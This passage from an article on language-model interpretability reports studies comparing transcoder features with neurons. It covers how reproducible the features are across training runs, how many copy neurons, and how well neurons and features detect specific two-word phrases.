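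This is compatible with the low correlations in Claude 3 Sonnet, because Templeton and colleagues counted every sampled feature equally, no matter how rarely it was active, and looked at the middle of the model.

The copies were also more reproducible than other features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 32,000 features twice, about 9,800 features had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. They conclude that only the copies correspond stably to something in the model. Their results for wider transcoders don't fully support this. With a million features, more than half of the 22,000 matched features were not copies of neurons.

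The same study contains the best evidence against relying on neurons. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but neurons were clearly harder to interpret when the test included weaker activations. Neurons also missed specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features but almost never for neurons, even though the neurons had a high average AUC of 0.988.
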